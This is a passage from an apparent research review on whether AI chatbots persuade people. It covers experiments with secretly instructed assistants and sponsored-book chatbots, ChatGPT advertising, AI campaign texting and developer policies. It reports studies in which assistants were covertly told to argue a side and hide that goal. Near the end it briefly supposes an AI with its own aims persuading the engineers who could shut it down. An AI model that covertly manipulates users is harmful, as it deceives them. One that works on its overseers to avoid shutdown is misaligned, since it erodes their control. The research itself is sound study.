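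Rare openings explain only part of the result. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an estimate of 0.068 SD for the people who heard an argument because of the instruction, assuming it affected no one else. If rare openings were the whole explanation, this estimate should have been close to the 0.36 SD from the open conversation.

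The hidden arguments were also short. Conversations that included one typically had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hearing them more often didn't seem to make up for this. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most chances to make the argument. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. Even the top third averaged fewer than two such conversations, so this is weak evidence about the effect of an assistant making the same point every day.

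Fading probably contributed too. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 SD, about twice the overall estimate. The researchers didn't randomize who had a recent conversation, so this difference could have other causes.

The models were persuasive enough. In a separate survey experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 moved attitudes to basic income by 0.56 SD and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82 SD in a single conversation. Hidden persuasion also worked when the researchers supplied the topic. In July they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they had secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give both sides. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The effect was 0.10 SD after three weeks and had mostly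 disappeared after nine weeks.

### The risk of losing users

People partly noticed what the assistant was doing. Those in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased, by 0.13 and 0.12 SD. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, less than 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Participants' trust in the assistant and the number of messages they sent didn't measurably change, but they were being paid to use it. People who can easily switch to a rival might react more strongly.

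Arguing more forcefully would persuade more people but also make the attempt more obvious. Participants were 1.55 SD more likely to say that the openly persuasive conversation was an attempt to persuade them than to say this of a conversation about autumn. Velez and colleagues also used the openly persuasive instruction to generate new replies to opening messages from the experiment. A model that predicts which replies users prefer rated the original, subtler replies 0.41 SD higher.

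For an AI company, adding a hidden instruction costs almost nothing, so cost per vote is a small obstacle. If a company had 50 million American users, an effect of 1 percentage point would amount to 500,000 people. The experiment can't confirm that the true effect on the ballot-style question is above zero, but Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. The company would have to weigh this potential influence against the risk of losing users and being exposed. Outsiders could detect a hidden instruction by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political.

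The experiment's design probably made persuasion easier than it would be elsewhere. People tend to hold weak opinions on the topic it used, and the payments and suggested topics created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. A company could get more openings by pushing a general left-wing or right-wing view instead of a single policy, but outsiders would also have more chances to notice.

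Other features of the experiment may have made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained, and they didn't train the models to be more persuasive or feed them biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only weeks, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. A determined company could do more, so the experiment's result is better evidence about one cautious kind of manipulation than about the most an assistant could achieve.

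### Reactions to political outreach by AI

A campaign could instead be open about what it is doing and ask voters to talk to its chatbot. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how people feel about such an invitation. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain in February and March 2026. Each participant named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation was meant to inform or to persuade, and whether it would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

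The table gives the average change in people's answers on seven-point scales, with the American result first and the British second.

| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18, −0.23 | 0.02, −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.50, −0.57 | −0.58, −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.30, −0.31 | −0.44, −0.31 |
| Feeling of a threat to one's freedom | +0.87, +0.79 | +0.19, +0.27 |
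| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42, +0.56 | +0.38, +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.38, +0.40 | +0.55, +0.48 |

People disliked both persuasion and AI. All the differences were statistically significant except AI's effects on willingness to take part and persuasion's effect on it in the United States. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that AI would make persuasion attempts look even worse, but found no sign of this. In Britain, the penalty for a persuasive chatbot was smaller on several outcomes than the sum of the separate penalties for persuasion and AI.

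AI didn't reduce people's willingness to talk, which is the most useful result for a campaign. British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to a chatbot than to a human, so chatbots might reach some people whom canvassers can't. But using a chatbot hurts the campaign's reputation, even among people who only hear about the chatbot.

However, these answers were about a hypothetical invitation, and saying that one might talk to a campaign's chatbot takes much less effort than doing it. Average willingness was 3.6 out of 7 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, which suggests that people were almost undecided about joining in. When Chen and colleagues showed people real invitations on Meta, about 0.4% typed a reply without being paid.

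### How often people raise politics themselves

A persuader wouldn't need invitations or hidden remarks if people often asked chatbots about politics. The best figures on how often they do are for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, uses data Anthropic released on conversations in April and May 2026. Two reports by Anthropic cover later periods. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examines 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day in November.

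| Period in 2026 | Subject | Share of American conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Politics and public record | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

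In the spring, politics was the 66th most common of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Its share of conversations rose by about 20% in states that held primary elections in May. In late September, only about one conversation in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues also found few political conversations on their own platform. During the experiment, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

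Even the broader category overstates the opportunities to change someone's vote. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that political use of chatbots is "overwhelmingly practical". People ask what a policy means or want help with a form, a benefit, a tax question or a letter to an official. An assistant would have trouble fitting an argument about a Senate candidate into most of these conversations.

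A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has five chatbot conversations a day during the last month of a campaign has 150, and at 0.51%, about 0.8 of them would concern the election. A few politically interested people probably account for much of the total. As Velez and colleagues note, such people also tend to have the firmest opinions. Claude's users may not be typical of chatbot users.

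The Election Day figures are a more serious qualification. The share of conversations about elections was about ten times what it had been in late September, and on Election Day an effect needs to last only until the person votes. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports a much lower share, just over 1% across the company's products in the weeks before that year's presidential election, but the comparison is loose because the period and range of products differ.

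Most people who asked AI about elections in 2026 wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that people asked for help deciding how to vote far more often in judicial races and on ballot measures, where conventional persuasion also works best. A biased assistant would have its best opportunity to influence votes in these contests, with users who had raised the subject themselves and wanted a full answer.

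Only the company that runs the assistant, or someone who can influence its answers, has that opportunity. Other persuaders still have to buy attention, and cheap AI doesn't create more of it. If chatbots make attention more valuable, its price will probably rise. The scaling premise therefore holds for producing persuasive conversations, which now cost a few cents each, but not for getting people to have them.

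## Whether sellers and campaigns are adopting AI persuasion

According to the market-efficiency argument, if AI has made persuasion cheap and effective, sellers and campaigns will shift money to it. They have now had some time to do so, and the November 2026 US midterms gave campaigns an obvious opportunity.

Adoption is limited evidence that AI persuasion works, because persuaders often buy things that don't work, as eBay and many television advertisers did. A rush into AI persuasion would show only that buyers expect it to work. Slow adoption would also be ambiguous, because most of the large experiments date from 2025 or later, national campaigns in the United States run on a two-year cycle, and many campaigns were slow to take up message testing even though it is cheap and helps. The best evidence would be persuaders running randomized tests and then continuing to raise their budgets.

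It also matters how sellers and campaigns use AI, because some uses don't involve the conversational persuasion that the experiments measured. A company might place an advertisement beside a chatbot's answer, for example, or a campaign might have a chatbot draft its press releases.

### A chatbot that recommends books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what a seller could gain from a persuasive chatbot. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. Some people used an ordinary search page. Others told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them a few books at a time. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20%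 of the time.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the search results | 22.4% (18.3 to 26.5) | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutral description | 26.8% (22.5 to 31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% (56.4 to 65.9) | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% (50.6 to 60.4) | 35.1% |
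| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% (35.9 to 45.5) | 9.5% |

The last column shows what share of the books people named as promoted were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not clearly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised that share from 27% to 61% with the same layout. This comparison is fairer than the one with search, because nothing on the search page argued for any particular book. The five models were about equally persuasive.

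The chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored books, and they also made the alternatives sound less appealing by adding caveats or describing them flatly. These two habits best predicted whether people chose a sponsored book. The chatbots rarely made things up. Salvi and colleagues didn't randomize the tactics, so a chatbot may have used some of them more with people who were already easy to persuade.

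Labels and a warning had little effect. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with a drop of up to about 12. The researchers recruited the people who saw labels about three weeks after the people who didn't, so this comparison isn't strictly randomized. Without labels, only 22% of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported noticing any bias.

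After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of conviction, since people who had only given in to the chatbot should have taken the cash more often. But the rates would also be similar if people were nearly indifferent between several titles that matched their request and the chatbot decided which one they took. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can redirect a choice, but not that it can make people want a book more.

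Redirection is still valuable to whoever sells the sponsored book. Suppose 35 of every 100 shoppers keep their book, whether or not it is sponsored. About 8 of those 35 books are sponsored when the seller pays for a high place in the search results, and about 21 are sponsored when the chatbot persuades shoppers, but the total is 35 either way. This is a clear case of what Marshall called combative advertising. It counts against the visibility premise, because a researcher who looked only at total book sales would find no effect.

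The stakes were low. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2, so people barely wanted the books. The researchers had also asked participants not to look up anything else about the titles, but somebody buying a car would read other reviews. On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote books to people likely to enjoy them, whereas the experiment promoted books at random.

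### Advertising in ChatGPT

The advertising OpenAI sells is closer to paid placement than to a persuasive chatbot. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) require ads to be clearly distinguishable from ChatGPT and forbid them to imitate its voice. The company also keeps ads out of conversations about subjects like grief, serious financial hardship or emotional dependence on the chatbot, where people might be unusually easy to influence.

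AI helps choose which advertisements people see in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what a person wants over several messages, and the system then runs an auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. AI may therefore improve the targeting, but it isn't used to argue with the person who sees the advertisement.

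ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly since OpenAI launched it in February 2026. It had more than 100,000 advertisers by October, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ad sales had reached an annualized rate of $1 billion, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the rate as $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales at the end of November. The last figure may reflect one very busy week. If it held for a year, it would be about 0.2% of the $1.34 trillion that WARC forecasts for advertising worldwide.

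Much of the growth in the number of advertisers came as OpenAI opened its sales system to new countries and smaller firms. In August, $1 billion a year across 20,000 advertisers averaged $50,000 each. By the autumn the average was probably $20,000 or less. Many of the newcomers must be running small trials that they could end.

The published returns don't show that the trials are succeeding. OpenAI cites an online shop that made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on advertising over 28 days. If the shop's margin is 30%, it earned 90 cents on those sales, so it lost money even if the advertisements caused every sale. *Stream turns developer questions into qualified pipeline*, another of OpenAI's success stories, reports a roughly twofold return on advertising spending.

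The advertisements may not have caused every sale, either. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes counting what people do after they click, the kind of evidence that misled eBay. BlueAlpha, which sells measurement services, pointed out in *How to Measure Whether ChatGPT Ads Actually Drive Revenue* (2026) that Meta and Google supported tests of how many sales their advertisements add, while ChatGPT did not as of June.

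Some buyers were disappointed. The Keyword reported that during the pilot, when the minimum commitment was $200,000, people clicked on 0.91% of ChatGPT's advertisements, compared with 6.4% on Google Search. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about a lack of results days before OpenAI announced its first billion. These complaints are not experimental evidence, and a low click rate need not mean a poor return if each click costs little enough. Neither side has published the randomized test that would settle the question.

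Salvi and colleagues note that several large companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI products. But spending on ChatGPT's advertisements mostly shows that companies will pay to appear where more than a billion people a week ask questions. It is poor evidence about the value of a chatbot that argues for a product, because OpenAI doesn't sell advertisers that service.

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

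Political campaigns have moved closer to the technique in the experiments. Several companies now sell chatbots that converse with voters by text message. A person almost always writes and sends the opening text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. One of the companies, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It hoped for more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that many by the summer.

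Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting the technology faster than Democrats, but supporters of both parties have used it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who is "personally pretty against AI" but decided to use it, which he called probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. The chatbots also record what voters care about, so a campaign could find them worth buying even if they persuaded nobody.

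The best-documented case is Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people got a text and over 10,000 replied, or about 1 in 110. Deseret News (2026) adds that the conversations took place in less than three weeks. These figures come from the people who ran the programme and don't measure whether the conversations changed any votes.

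Taylor won by a wide margin, but that is almost no evidence of whether the chatbot worked. Suppose the chatbot won over a net 10% of the people who replied, roughly what the better survey experiments would suggest for an unfamiliar contest. That is 1,000 votes, or 0.09% of the people texted. If Defend Our Courts had texted only a random half of its list and could have seen every ballot, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of about 0.09 percentage points between the two halves.

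A better test would randomize the conversation instead of the text message. The chatbot could discuss the election with half of the people who reply and an unrelated topic with the other half, as Kalla and Broockman's canvassers did at the door. Even if only a tenth of the 10,000 answered a later survey, an effect of 10 percentage points would be about three times the standard error. Any company with a few large clients could run this experiment, but there seem to be no public randomized results on votes or voting intentions from the 2026 texting programmes.

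Low reply rates also raise the cost of each conversation. At a hypothetical price of 3 cents per text, Wisconsin's 110 texts per reply would come to $3.30 per conversation, in the same range as the $2.39 to $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid to recruit people online. A partner at Vector Political, another texting company, was more optimistic. He told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those go on to exchange ten or more texts. But he also said that the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per 100 texts. Both claims could be true if most replies are too short to count as conversations, as a request to stop would be.

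The reply rate could easily fall. Jessica Alter, whose organization Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, and that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate". Phones also now filter out some of these messages, according to *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* in Campaigns & Elections. Something similar happened to patent-medicine pamphlets, but voters are tiring of the texts before most campaigns have put a capable chatbot behind them.

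Some established texting companies refuse to sell AI conversations. The head of Peerly considers them unethical, and a co-head of Scale to Win worries that a chatbot might give voters false information, or that voters might provoke it into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. Campaigns that use the chatbots often keep quiet about it, partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public would react, so the true number of users is probably higher than reported.

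### Campaigns' attempts to shape chatbot answers

Campaigns that text voters still have to get them to reply, but they can avoid this problem by influencing the assistants that voters already consult. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but it compared the candidates on the criteria he gave. Other voters told NPR they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage.

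In races like these, a candidate can change an assistant's answer by changing what it finds online. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports on CampSight, a system that the liberal group Run for Something built to track chatbots' answers about candidates. A candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't recognize the office as real. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that the site would list the race. A consultant at Dewey Digital advises candidates to make sure they also appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that AI developers use.

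Run for Something's technology chief told Marketplace that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over these answers. That may be true in an obscure race, where a few pages can be most of what exists about a candidate. A candidate for president or senator has to compete with thousands of news stories, and rivals can hire the same consultants. Nobody has measured how many votes candidates gain by trying to influence the answers.

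Marketplace also cites a summer survey in which 87% of campaigns and strategists were using AI in their work. The figure covers any use of AI, so it doesn't measure how many were using it to persuade people.

### What developers allow

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit campaigns from using its models to send automated texts, run chatbots that talk to voters, or write messages for particular individuals or groups, even if a person reviews each message. Campaigns may use the company's products for internal work and to draft speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt. It also refuses political advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) confirmed both the campaigning restrictions and the advertising ban two weeks before the midterms.

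Anthropic banned campaigning and lobbying outright during the 2024 US presidential election, according to its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024). By April 2026 it treated requests to create campaign content as legitimate but still forbade deceptive campaigns, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found that Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns and that xAI has no clear election policy.

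A campaign that one developer turns away can therefore go to another, or run an open model on its own computers. It would probably lose little, since a persuasive chatbot doesn't need the most advanced AI. The rules probably slow adoption mainly among cautious campaigns and the companies that serve them.

Laws have so far required disclosure rather than banning the practice. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Disclosure may not deter many people from talking. A founder of Convos told Campaigns & Elections that some people are more willing to reply when they know it is an AI. That is only an anecdote from a seller, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also found that AI didn't make people less willing to talk. In the book experiment, labels did little to reduce persuasion once the conversation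 had started.

### Reasons to hold back a technique that works

Companies that run popular assistants have both the most to gain and the most to lose from conversational persuasion. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, even restrained hidden persuasion made people slightly less willing to keep using the assistant. In the book experiment, when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, compared with an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. OpenAI seems to take such reactions seriously even for clearly separate advertisements. According to LeoDex's *OpenAI bans political ads as ChatGPT begins ad testing in US* (2026), it did not show them to its higher-paying subscribers when it began testing.

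A hypothetical example shows how this could outweigh the gains. A company earns $3 a year per user from separate advertisements and $20 from subscriptions and other business. Letting its chatbot argue for sponsored products would double the advertising income to $6. The company would still be worse off if more than about 12% of its users left, even though the technique had worked. If advertising were its only income, it would be worse off only if more than half left. A company that funds a free assistant through advertising therefore has much more reason to try this than one that relies on subscriptions.

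So far, the market has moved quickly into advertising beside AI conversations and more tentatively into AI texting. Neither trend is good evidence that AI persuasion is worth the money, because sellers have published clicks, conversations and attributed sales instead of randomized results. OpenAI's rules keep chatbots that openly argue for a sponsor out of the largest assistant, so the scarcity of such chatbots isn't good evidence that they would fail.

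Online shops may be a better test. Customers already expect a shop to sell them things, so a persuasive shopping assistant puts less trust at risk. The shop can also randomize who gets the assistant and count the purchases. A shop that carries every brand gains nothing from persuading a customer to buy one book instead of another equally profitable one, but it gains if it can steer people toward products with higher margins or charge publishers for recommending their books.

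## Reasons the past record may not carry over to AI

The adoption of AI persuasion so far doesn't show how well it works in ordinary life. Anyone who expects small effects there still needs a reason to think that the weak record of advertisements and leaflets applies to AI.

### The case for expecting little change

The best-known sceptics, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, mostly give reasons that concern audiences. In the essay for Transformer, Simon argues that people are wary of political messages and that any message has to compete for scarce attention. People already avoid or discount information from politicians and news outlets they distrust, and Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on following little political news however much they use AI, so AI is more likely to reinforce their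 habits than to change them. According to Mercier's theory of vigilance, people evolved to weigh a speaker's motives and arguments, so their resistance might last even when the speaker is an AI.

The sceptics also correctly forecast that AI would have little influence on the 2024 elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay point out that they had expressed doubts about AI's influence on elections in a 2023 paper with Mercier, and traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI the following year. But in 2024 the public mainly feared fake images and false stories, and campaigns seem to have made little use of persuasive chatbots, so the elections didn't test the technique that later did well in experiments.

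Simon accepts those experiments and finds them unsurprising, since people respond to strong arguments. The sceptical case then depends mostly on attention. In Zaller's terms, AI has raised the chance that people accept a message once they receive it, but the sceptics expect the chance of receiving it to stay low. Recruiting people to talk to a chatbot is expensive, which supports the sceptics when the persuader is an outsider, but a company whose assistant people already consult doesn't need to recruit them.

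Simon is more worried about trust. If governments, parties and news organizations use AI carelessly, people may lose faith in them even if AI never changes a vote.

### Scarce human time

Most of the evidence that persuasion has weak effects comes from brief contacts, such as a video, a leaflet or a few minutes on a doorstep. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes argues that past persuaders lacked time to interact with people personally, which AI companions, tutors, therapists and assistants could do for months. Barnes gave a 30% chance that, well before AI could plan strategically over long periods, developers could build a companion that influenced the opinions of about half of its users as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. Barnes gave the same odds for an assistant that about half of its users would trust more than their friends on questions they couldn't check.

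Repeated contact might also make up for the fading of persuasive effects. As Barnes notes, a persuader needn't change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if the person comes back before the effect wears off. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and a third of the effect remains a month later. If the person had one conversation a month, and each had the same initial effect and faded at the same rate, they would eventually stay between 5 and 15 points from where they started.

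One weakness of the comparison with partners is that like-minded people tend to choose each other, so a couple's agreement doesn't show how much either has persuaded the other. Partners also share a home and a future, which may matter more than the hours they spend talking. The one long experiment, by Velez and colleagues, found almost no effect over eight weeks, although the assistant rarely got to make its argument. Barnes is right that the record of advertising is a poor guide to how talking with an AI over a long time affects people's views, but there is little evidence yet that it affects them much.

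### Searching for the right message

Cheap computation might also help persuaders find better messages. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats the search as a mathematical problem. A persuader knows a number of facts and chooses which ones to report. The listener updates their beliefs on the reported facts, *R*, by the rules of probability. The persuader wants the listener's belief in some claim, *E*, to reach a threshold *p*, so the question is whether any selection of facts satisfies

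π(*E* | *R*) ≥ *p*

where π(*E* | *R*) is the probability the listener gives to *E* after hearing *R*.

The search is hard because one fact can change what another means. A new engine sounds like a good reason to buy a used car until the buyer learns that the car is only two years old. A seller therefore can't just rate each fact separately, and may have to consider combinations. There are about a million ways to select from 20 facts, and about a trillion ways to select from 40.

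Wojtowicz concludes that the problem is "NP-complete". Anyone can quickly check whether a given selection works, but no known method quickly finds a working selection in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. To see why, suppose a listener has many separate doubts. Each fact settles some of them but also slightly weakens the case, so the persuader needs a small set of facts that settles them all. Finding such a set is a well-known hard problem called set cover. Wojtowicz's own proof uses a related problem, exact cover, but mistakenly treats groups that have no member common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The set-cover argument reaches the same conclusion without that mistake.

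The result helps explain why law and politics employ so many skilled people, and why a persuader can change minds with facts that were already public, because listeners can follow a case they would never have put together themselves. The result also weakens the discovery premise, because even competent persuaders may have missed good messages that were too hard to find.

Cheaper computation would let a persuader try more selections of facts, and do so separately for each listener. But trying every selection soon becomes infeasible, since each additional fact doubles the number. A thousand times as much computing power would cover only about ten more facts. This is the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that some problems are easy. If each fact bears on the claim independently, the persuader can report just the favourable ones. A persuader can also settle for a good selection instead of looking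 for the best.

Computation cannot reveal what listeners already believe, and it does not help when no selection of facts would be enough to persuade them. The theorem also doesn't show how much better the best message is than an ordinary one. The measured gains from searching for better messages have been modest so far. In the 2025 *Science* study, having a second model pick the most persuasive draft added less than 3 points.

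A bigger search might find larger persuasion effects. Barnes calculated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, about 500 times as many as the researchers used to train the model that picked the drafts. Barnes also saw a problem with such data, because what people say right after a conversation may not match what they believe or do later.

### Exceptional persuaders

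The average advertisement is a poor guide to the most that persuasion can do. Barnes proposes a lower bound based on what the most charismatic humans could achieve with plenty of time and information about the person they are talking to. Some cult leaders have convinced followers to give up their savings and families, which no advertisement has done.

AI might even surpass these people by combining their strengths. If 20 charismatic people could each win over a different 5% of the public, a machine that imitated all 20 and chose the right one for each listener could win over everybody. If they all appealed to the same 5%, the machine would do no better than any one of them.

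But accounts of cult leaders focus on the people who joined and tend to leave out the many who walked away. A preacher who addresses 100,000 people and gains 500 devoted followers has a success rate of 0.5%, and many of the 500 may already have been looking for something to join. Followers also have friends in the group and see others defer to the leader. A chatbot that copied the leader's words would have neither advantage.

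Skill seems to matter less when random assignment removes this selection. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, even elite debaters were less than twice as persuasive as ordinary people. But these were single text conversations, so they are weak evidence about what a charismatic person can do over months.

An AI system could also benefit from selection, because it could talk to huge numbers of people and concentrate on the receptive ones. At the preacher's rate of 0.5%, a system with 100 million users would gain 500,000 followers. The history of exceptional persuaders is therefore weak evidence that AI could convert the average voter, but stronger evidence that a popular system could attract a large and devoted minority.

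### Rivals and suppliers

If both sides of a dispute use persuasive AI, their efforts may cancel out. But this requires both sides to have similar access to the technology, and on many issues only one side is well organized. In the contest model, a side with a much better technique than its rival usually won.

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what political elites would do if persuasion became cheaper. In each period, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies, depending on circumstances, and needs the support of half the public to enact it. The elite can pay to shift opinion, and a shift twice as large costs more than twice as much.

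Suppose the elite values its policy just enough to pay for a 10-percentage-point shift in opinion. If 65% of the public oppose the policy, the elite gives up, because it would need a 15-point shift. Now suppose the cost of any shift falls by three quarters. If cost rises with the square of the shift, a shift of up to 20 points is worth paying for, so the elite moves opinion to an even split and gets its policy.

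The elite also has a reason to keep opinion near an even split, because its preference may change and a small push would then produce a majority for whichever policy it prefers. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull" and finds that cheaper persuasion moves opinion toward an even split faster. When two opposed elites alternate in power, each has a competing incentive to push opinion so far to its own side that the rival can't afford to reverse it. If the rival can afford a shift of only 10 points, 61% support is safe. Cheaper persuasion can therefore make the public either more divided or more united.

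Kunievsky's model assumes that persuasion works, so it isn't evidence of how persuasive AI is. The elites in it also take turns, so it can't show what happens when rivals try to persuade the same people at once. But in the model, opinion stays near 50% even though persuasion is powerful, so an observer could easily conclude that nobody can change minds.

Access may also depend on the few companies that build the best models. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna largely accepts Mercier's view that people are vigilant, and doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than humans. But McKenna worries that AI can argue for any conclusion on a huge scale, while only a handful of companies have the resources to build it. Because people get most of their arguments from others, a company that supplied a large share of them could change which arguments people hear, even if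 each argument was no better than a person's and the company had good intentions.

AI has since beaten elite debaters, so McKenna probably underestimated its skill. But the debaters caught up when researchers limited the AI's speed and the length of its messages, which fits McKenna's emphasis on quantity. The argument is weaker on distribution, because a company can generate a billion arguments overnight, but they have no effect unless people read them. McKenna's concern therefore applies best to companies whose assistants people already ask for arguments. An experiment that compares one conversation with none would not detect a gradual change in the arguments in circulation.

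A company that only sells models to persuaders has less power, because its customers can switch suppliers. It could still refuse to serve one side or offer that side a weaker model, and the models that Chen and colleagues tested did differ in persuasiveness.

### Persuaders who don't need a profit

A government or an ideological movement can lose money on persuasion for years, and it can use methods that would drive away a shop's customers. The market record therefore provides less evidence about what such persuaders could achieve.

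Governments have tried hard to influence people, though. Barnes cites an estimate that people working for the Chinese government wrote about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the country's total. Russia's Internet Research Agency reportedly spent $1.25 million a month on disinformation during the 2016 American election, which Barnes considers very little. Barnes finds that the measured effects of propaganda and misinformation are small, for example 1 or 2 percentage points of the vote, but people had often seen only a few minutes of it a week. Barnes also mentions MKUltra, a secret CIA programme that looked for ways to control minds. It had little success, though Barnes has the impression that the research was not very careful.

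Propagandists may understand their own results even less well than advertisers do. They have no sales to count, and an official who reports failure to an authoritarian government takes a risk. Some propagandists weren't trying to persuade anyone. A leaked report that Barnes thought slightly dubious found that people who ran troll farms (groups that post under false identities) mostly wanted money and posted whatever attracted attention. The record of propaganda is therefore decent evidence that mass-produced posts have small effects, but weak evidence about the effects of a patient conversation with each citizen.

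An AI system with aims of its own would be a new kind of persuader. It might need to convince only a few people, such as the engineers who could shut it down, and it might talk to them every day. Average effects on voters are a poor guide to that situation. However, the engineers would have more reason to be suspicious than paid survey participants, and they could consult colleagues and inspect the system.

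AI could also influence people without anyone intending it. Barnes warns that training assistants on customers' approval may produce assistants that tell people what they want to hear. This would strengthen existing opinions, so researchers who looked only for changed minds would miss the effect.

### How audiences adapt

People may learn to distrust persuasive chatbots, as buyers of patent medicine eventually learned to distrust the pamphlets that advertised it. Three experiments suggest that distrust can considerably reduce AI's persuasive effects.

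In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a chatbot that usually argued against their initial view. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. Among those who read no warning, opinions moved about 8.4 points toward the chatbot's side.

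*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 British adults. One group saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot's content as AI-generated. Another saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

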